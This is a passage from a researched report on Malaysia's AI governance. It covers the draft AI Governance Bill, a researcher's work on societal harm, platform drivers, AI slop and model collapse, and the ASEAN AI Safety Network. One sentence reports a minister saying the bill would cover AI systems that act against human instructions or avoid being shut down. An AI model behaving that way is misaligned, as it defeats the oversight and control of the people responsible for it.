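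The government had already taken a softer approach, issuing national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024. The International Science Council (2025) noted that Malaysia had no specific AI legislation and intended the guidelines to work alongside existing laws. In June 2025 the Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was still weighing new laws against standards for each sector and thought high-risk industries might need legislation, according to The Sun Daily's *Malaysia prepares legal framework for AI governance, says Gobind* (2025).

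ASEAN cannot legislate for its members, so its approach is also non-binding. The ASEAN (2025) roadmap on responsible AI groups its actions under internal governance, skills, risk monitoring and cooperation.

Businesses have argued for restraint because of the cost of regulation. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), published by the consultancy Access Partnership to encourage companies to respond to the government's plans, warned of "potentially onerous" compliance requirements. At a closed-door roundtable in Kuala Lumpur on 11 June 2026, industry participants and competition policy specialists said that rules designed for large platforms could burden smaller firms disproportionately. Others pointed out that laws on data protection, communications and cybercrime already covered many harms from AI, and wanted a new law to fill gaps and clarify who was accountable.

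Khazanah Research Institute describes Tan as a key discussant at that meeting. Others present included a manager from the National AI Office, a senior data protection official and a Microsoft director. The organiser's account, Tech for Good Institute's *Shaping AI governance in Malaysia*, does not identify which participant expressed which view, so none can be attributed to Tan.

Starting with standards makes sense in a country that mostly uses foreign systems and lacks people to enforce a complicated law. Officials can also revise a standard much faster than Parliament can amend an act. But a voluntary approach is poorly suited to Tan's recommendation on oversight, since companies have little reason to volunteer evidence of the harm they cause. Tan and Nik Sharifulden acknowledged that oversight would probably depend on legal requirements for transparency or some other mandatory reporting.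 At least this part of the framework would need to be compulsory early on, or the government would have little evidence for deciding when to tighten the rest.

They also saw law as a way to encourage adoption. Clear intellectual property rules, for example, could make companies more confident about using AI. The people they consulted suggested that any general AI act be modular, with a basic law and separate sectoral rules and standards that officials could update without returning to Parliament.

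### What Malaysia has done since

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched the National AI Office on 12 December 2024 as a temporary body under MyDIGITAL Corporation, a government agency. SoyaCincau's *National AI Office officially opens its door* (2024) reported that the office's long-term structure was undecided, including whether it would have regulatory power. Participants in the August roundtable had disagreed on that question.

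On 28 July 2026 the office became AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital. AI Malaysia lists six functions, including coordinating policy across government, carrying out the National AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2030, and running a new Malaysia AI Safety Institute. This arrangement is close to the coordinating agency that Tan's institute had proposed, but further from the independent oversight she and her colleagues wanted, because the corporation that runs the safety institute must also speed up AI adoption.

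The government has also moved from guidelines towards law. On 10 July 2026 the National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill, which would be the country's first AI law to cover every sector. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) sets out the main proposals. A Central AI Authority would oversee a national framework, investigate incidents and enforce the rules. Regulators with enough expertise could adapt the framework to their own sectors. Developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems would have to give "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance.

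The structure resembles the modular act in Tan and Nik Sharifulden's article. This does not show that they influenced it, since the idea came from people they had consulted, and officials had attended the institute's roundtable. The consultation paper's explanation of human dignity, which requires that individuals are "not reduced to mere data points", is also close to Tan's language on digital doubles, but such language is common in writing on data protection.

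The bill would sort AI systems into three tiers of risk. It would ban any system that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm, whereas the European draft that Tan praised in 2023 listed specific uses to ban, such as social scoring. Under the bill, a social scoring system developed and deployed without such intent would presumably not be banned, although it could still count as high risk and need a risk assessment, human oversight and monitoring.

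According to Baker McKenzie, four kinds of harm set the threshold: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the constitution, and breach of any written law. These cover many of the accidents and crimes in the January 2025 report, but they fit its structural risks badly, because a wave of redundancies or a slow rise in inequality can occur without breaking any law or physically injuring anyone. It is also unclear how they would apply to the sentencing software in Sabah and Sarawak, since a biased recommendation could still lead to a lawful prison term. The bill would exempt systems used solely for national defence or security, so its effect on state surveillance will depend partly on how broadly officials interpret that exemption.

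The bill's incident reporting requirement is the part closest to what Tan asked for in Sarawak. Developers and deployers would have to report incidents, possibly including near misses. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November 2026 that the reports would help the government find patterns of risk and improve safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He also described plans for mandatory responses to high-risk AI, including chatbots that children may come to depend on emotionally. Tan and her colleagues wanted data on harm to hold government to account as well as to inform it, so it matters whether researchers and the public will be able to see the reports.

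On one point the government has gone further than Tan advised. She told her Sarawak audience to concentrate on how people use AI every day and not be distracted by talk of superintelligence or sentient machines. In October 2026 Gobind said the bill would address AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. A system does not have to be superintelligent or sentient to do either. The framework in Tan's own report was broader than her advice, because its category of accidental risk, in which a system departs from its intended goal, could include both behaviours.

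The government had hoped to finish the bill by the end of 2026. In September, Gobind gave the first quarter of 2027 as the latest date for bringing it to Parliament, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October, The Star reported that he expected to table it early in the new year.

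## Studies of platform work, AI-generated content and regional AI safety

The harms that set the threshold in Malaysia's bill, such as death and bodily injury, mostly happen to a particular person. Tan sees this focus on individuals as a common weakness in AI rules. At the International Legal Conference on Online Harms 2024, she argued that most frameworks protect individuals, for example from privacy breaches, but overlook damage to democratic processes, the rule of law and equality. Khazanah Research Institute's *Beyond Individual Harm* (2025) summarises the talk. She had developed the argument in 2023, and later applied it to app-based drivers and AI-generated content.

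### The argument about societal harm

In *Visualising societal harms of AI*, Tan (2023) started from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's definition of harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". Smuha distinguished three levels of harm. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as someone police wrongly accuse because of a biased facial recognition system. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to people who share a trait, such as skin colour. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as a fair election, even if nobody can identify a personal loss.

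Enforcement is difficult because data protection law largely relies on the injured person to complain and seek redress. A patient whose records leak can do that, but a voter who thinks elections are becoming less trustworthy has no better claim than any other voter. Smuha therefore borrowed from environmental law, where authorities can assess and monitor pollution without waiting for a victim to sue.

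Tan thought Smuha had not made clear how societal harm differs from collective harm. She distinguished them by saying that societal harm affects relationships. She drew society as a network, with people as dots and their relationships as lines. Individual harm affects one dot, collective harm affects a group of dots, and societal harm damages the lines, including some between people whom AI has not harmed directly.

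Tan's example was political advertising about climate change in Europe. The research group Persuasion Lab had found that these adverts went disproportionately to younger users and reached far fewer older people. Automated systems send messages to whoever is most likely to respond, so the generations see different versions of the debate and may grow more hostile to each other. Nobody has an obvious legal complaint about seeing or not seeing an advert. The claim about hostility is the least supported part of the example, because the data only show who saw the adverts. Tan wrote only that the effect "presumably" reaches social ties.

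A critic could reply that the law already protects many shared interests. Election and competition authorities can act even when no individual has been injured, and one successful privacy case can make a company change its system for everyone. In Europe, where Tan's example comes from, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate. Even her most extreme case, the genocide in Myanmar and the hate speech that Facebook amplified, had victims who went to court. The institute's version of the article, Tan's *Visualising Societal Harms of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites a news report that Rohingya people were suing Facebook for £150 billion.

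That is a good answer to the claim that societal harm has no remedy, but it is less convincing in Southeast Asia, where such laws are rarer. Vietnam's AI law, the region's first comprehensive one, took effect on 1 March 2026 and requires testing, monitoring and human oversight of riskier systems. But Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, says such requirements are meant to reduce bad decisions about people, which is still mainly individual harm.

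Tan's diagram also lacks a way to tell a damaged relationship from one that has merely changed. Smuha's definition requires a wrongful setback, but new technology constantly changes how people deal with one another. The same problem arises in Tan's study of drivers.

### Drivers and algorithmic management

Tan wrote the study with Rachel Gong. The Carnegie Endowment published it as an article in April 2024, and their own institute published a peer-reviewed discussion paper making the same argument, *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations* (2024), in August. Tan's author page at the feminist network DAWN shows only a biography, so there is no sign that she wrote for DAWN as part of this project.

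The Carnegie version of *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia* (Tan and Gong, 2024) relies on published research, surveys and journalism. Algorithmic management means using software to do a manager's work, such as assigning and pricing jobs and monitoring and disciplining workers. On Grab, the region's largest ride-hailing app, the software matches a driver with a passenger, sets the fare and times the journey. Platforms also use it to adjust bonuses and penalties.

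Drivers see little of how this works. Often their only measure of performance is their customer rating, so they rush through traffic to protect it. They take unsuitable jobs hoping the app will rank them higher, and stay on call for long stretches because they don't know when work will come. Some complain that the app slows down offers when they are about to reach a bonus target, but they have no way to check whether it does. Challenging a decision can be just as hard. One Malaysian driver litigated for more than two and a half years to get her account back.

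Drivers are worse off because of business decisions as well as software. When platforms were fighting for market share, they subsidised fares and paid drivers well. Later there were too many drivers and investors wanted profits, so commissions rose and incentives shrank. Tan and Gong acknowledged that business decisions are hard to separate from the effects of algorithms. A taxi company with a human dispatcher could also take a bigger cut, but software lets a platform change terms for a huge workforce at once, with no manager for a driver to argue with.

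In their account, the societal harm is the change in drivers' relationships. Passengers return to the app rather than to a particular driver, so drivers cannot easily build a clientele, and they have little contact with managers or co-workers. Platforms avoid duties such as a minimum wage, paid leave and notice of dismissal by calling drivers "partners". They also know far more about the market than any driver does, and drivers have few alternatives. In a 2021 survey, 94% of Malaysian respondents preferred Grab to other ride-hailing apps, and even in Indonesia, where its rival Gojek was popular, 52% did.

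The evidence on whether app work isolates drivers is mixed. In early 2020 the researcher Fahmi Panimbang estimated that greater Jakarta had more than 5,000 driver communities, each with 10 to 100 members. Drivers met at roadside base camps and on WhatsApp, raised money for one another, helped after accidents and went on weekend trips. Tan and Gong saw these groups as compensating for the app's isolating effects, but the groups are also new relationships that grew up around app work. Other researchers have argued that Gojek made it easier for Indonesian motorcycle taxi drivers to organise, because it gave them a "pseudo-employer" to bargain with.

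Tan and Gong acknowledged that argument, and that much work in the region was informal before the apps arrived. So for many drivers, the fair comparison is with another insecure job. This makes the loss of employment rights look smaller, but the concentration of power remains a serious problem.

Governments in the region had mostly regulated drivers and vehicles. Tan and Gong wanted them to regulate platforms and their software too, consult workers and help them organise. They also wanted employment categories that covered app-based workers, though not necessarily as employees, since some drivers prefer flexible hours. As models, they cited Chinese rules from 2022, after which platforms registered their algorithms and reported giving couriers more time for deliveries, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts stricter rules on the largest platforms. Neither is strong evidence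 that drivers would benefit. The Chinese improvements were reported by the companies themselves, and the European act is about fair markets, so it would help workers mainly by giving them more platforms to choose from.

Malaysia has since passed a Gig Workers Act, in force from 31 March 2026. The Act keeps platform workers as independent contractors, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Platform Labor Laws Are Shaping Gig Work in Singapore and Malaysia*, whereas the European Union presumes a platform is an employer if it shows signs of controlling the work.

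### AI slop as pollution

In October and November 2025, Tan turned to AI's effect on what people read, watch and hear. In *AI Slop I*, Tan (2025) defined slop as low-quality AI content that seems convincing at first glance but has little substance. Unlike disinformation, slop does not require an intent to deceive. Its makers may not care whether it is true, as long as it attracts clicks.

Slop resembles pollution in that one careless article does little damage, but a large number make good information harder to find, and the people who profit leave the extra searching and checking to others. Tan (2025), in *AI Slop III*, described slop as noise that drowns out important signals, and truth as a shared resource that degrades when people neglect it. This gives her a clearer case of societal harm than the climate adverts did, and it suits the remedies Smuha took from environmental law.

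Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, also wants people to use the language of pollution for slop. The comparison is limited because deciding what counts as slop takes a judgement about quality, whereas scientists can measure a chemical in a river. Some scholars also find value in slop. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) wrote *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* in reply to a paper on slop's social function and aesthetic value that they thought had neglected the social and technical setting slop comes from.

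Tan gives examples of how cheaply AI slop can be produced. An entrepreneur named Jake Ward copied the structure of Exceljet, a popular site of Excel tutorials, and filled his version with 1,800 AI-generated pages within hours. He claimed to have diverted 3.6 million views in 18 months. His traffic fell sharply after he boasted about it, and observers suspected that Google had lowered his site in its search results. Platforms may therefore be able to limit slop, but they do not always want to. Meta launched a feed of AI-generated videos, while the music service Deezer said it would label AI tracks and limit their reach.

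The second article in the series, published on 6 November, is about creators and audiences. Tan wrote that AI companies often train models on creators' work without permission or payment, and that the output then competes with them. Spotify, which has a catalogue of 100 million tracks, said it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year. Amazon limited authors to three books a day, a limit too high to affect conventional authors. Small publishers were also losing visitors as people got answers from AI search.

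Tan worried less that audiences would believe false things than that they would no longer know what to believe. They might then fall back on existing biases and group loyalties, which would make it harder to agree on anything. She cited a study of 50 elections in 2024, 80% of which had incidents involving generative AI. The researchers logged 215 incidents and judged that 69% had a harmful role. In Malaysia's 2026 Johor state election, AI-generated posters from almost all parties flooded social media, according to The Star's *Navigating the AI slop* (2026). These examples show that AI content was common in elections, but they do not measure trust.

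She made a similar argument about science, drawing on the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the rate of breakthroughs stayed flat or fell, perhaps because important work is harder to notice among so many papers. AI gives reviewers more papers to read and more subtle errors to catch. Slop may have worsened the pattern but did not start it, since it is older than generative AI.

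### Model collapse

Tan ended the series with model collapse, a risk to the AI companies themselves. Models can lose quality when developers train them on other models' output. A model produces rare material less often than it appeared in the original data, so a second model trained only on that output sees less of it. After several rounds, the rare material disappears and errors build up. Tan compared this to making photocopies of photocopies. She relied on a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that "indiscriminate" training on generated content causes irreversible defects.

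Whether training on AI-generated data leads to model collapse can depend on how the data is used. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when generated data replaced the original data in each round, but not when it was added to the original data. Adding data is closer to what happens on the web, where older human writing remains as AI-generated content appears. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reported a less reassuring result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In their mathematical setting, even a small share of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew.

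These results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without collapsing. Developers can also filter their data and pay for human work. Tan noted that leading companies had signed licensing deals with publishers, though she doubted these would supply enough. She wrote in the same article that generative models were improving rapidly, three years after slop began to spread. Collapse is therefore a good reason to look after training data, but the damage to readers and creators is a stronger argument against slop.

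### Malaysia and regional AI safety

*Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, which Tan wrote with Bryan Yeoh, is about harms that one country cannot deal with alone. It was first published in June 2025, before the slop series, and the Tech for Good Institute republished it that December, after the series. Yeoh and Tan use "AI safety" broadly, to include criminal misuse as well as systems that go wrong.

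Yeoh and Tan thought that in early 2025 governments had turned from regulating AI towards speeding up its development, and that safety was being "sidelined". President Trump revoked an executive order on AI risks, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones. An AI summit in Paris focused less on safety than earlier ones had. The European Union promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI and dropped a planned directive on liability. The shift was less complete than they feared, since Vietnam's AI law took effect in 2026 and Malaysia began drafting its own.

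Yeoh and Tan's main example of a cross-border harm was online fraud. Scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia had adopted AI to automate their work, and traffickers had forced an estimated 200,000 or more people from the region and beyond to carry out the scams. They put total losses from the scams at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, a figure that does not separate out AI's contribution. Police cooperation and help for trafficking victims might do more than AI rules, and ASEAN has separate bodies for both.

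Yeoh and Tan's case for cooperation went beyond scams. They wanted countries to share data, monitor incidents together and help the less prepared. Common standards would make it cheaper for businesses to comply, and a bloc of 700 million people could bargain better with large states and technology companies. As ASEAN's chair in 2025, Malaysia was already championing an ASEAN AI Safety Network for research, safe adoption and a common voice in global debates. Yeoh and Tan asked it to continue this work after its year as chair by promoting AI safety through the network and backing programmes to help other members apply ASEAN's AI guides.

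Yeoh worked for the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which was already involved in the project. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), the Ministry of Digital ran the feasibility study and consultations through the centre. The article is therefore partly advocacy by an organisation with a stake in the network. It probably had little influence on the outcome, since ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the project in January 2025, five months before the article appeared.

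ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025. It is voluntary and non-binding, and it left ministers to settle the operating framework and funding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The declaration names civil society as a partner, which participants in Tan's 2019 focus groups would have welcomed. They would also have seen a weakness in the network, because it respects national sovereignty and cannot make a government act.

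In December 2025, the ASEAN AI Safety Network was planned to have a headquarters in Malaysia in early 2026, with a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026. Their *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) describes the network as a mechanism to support cooperation led by their existing working group on AI governance. Gobind said after the meeting that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

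It is unclear whether the secretariat has started work or who pays for it. ASEAN's recent chairs have also stressed other goals. At the May 2026 summit, which the Philippines chaired, leaders welcomed a plan for AI-powered growth among small businesses, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026). Singapore, the next chair, intends to push for wider AI adoption and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026).

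The Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam reported in *ASEAN* (2026) that on 17 November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security. A working secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would be an obvious body to run it.
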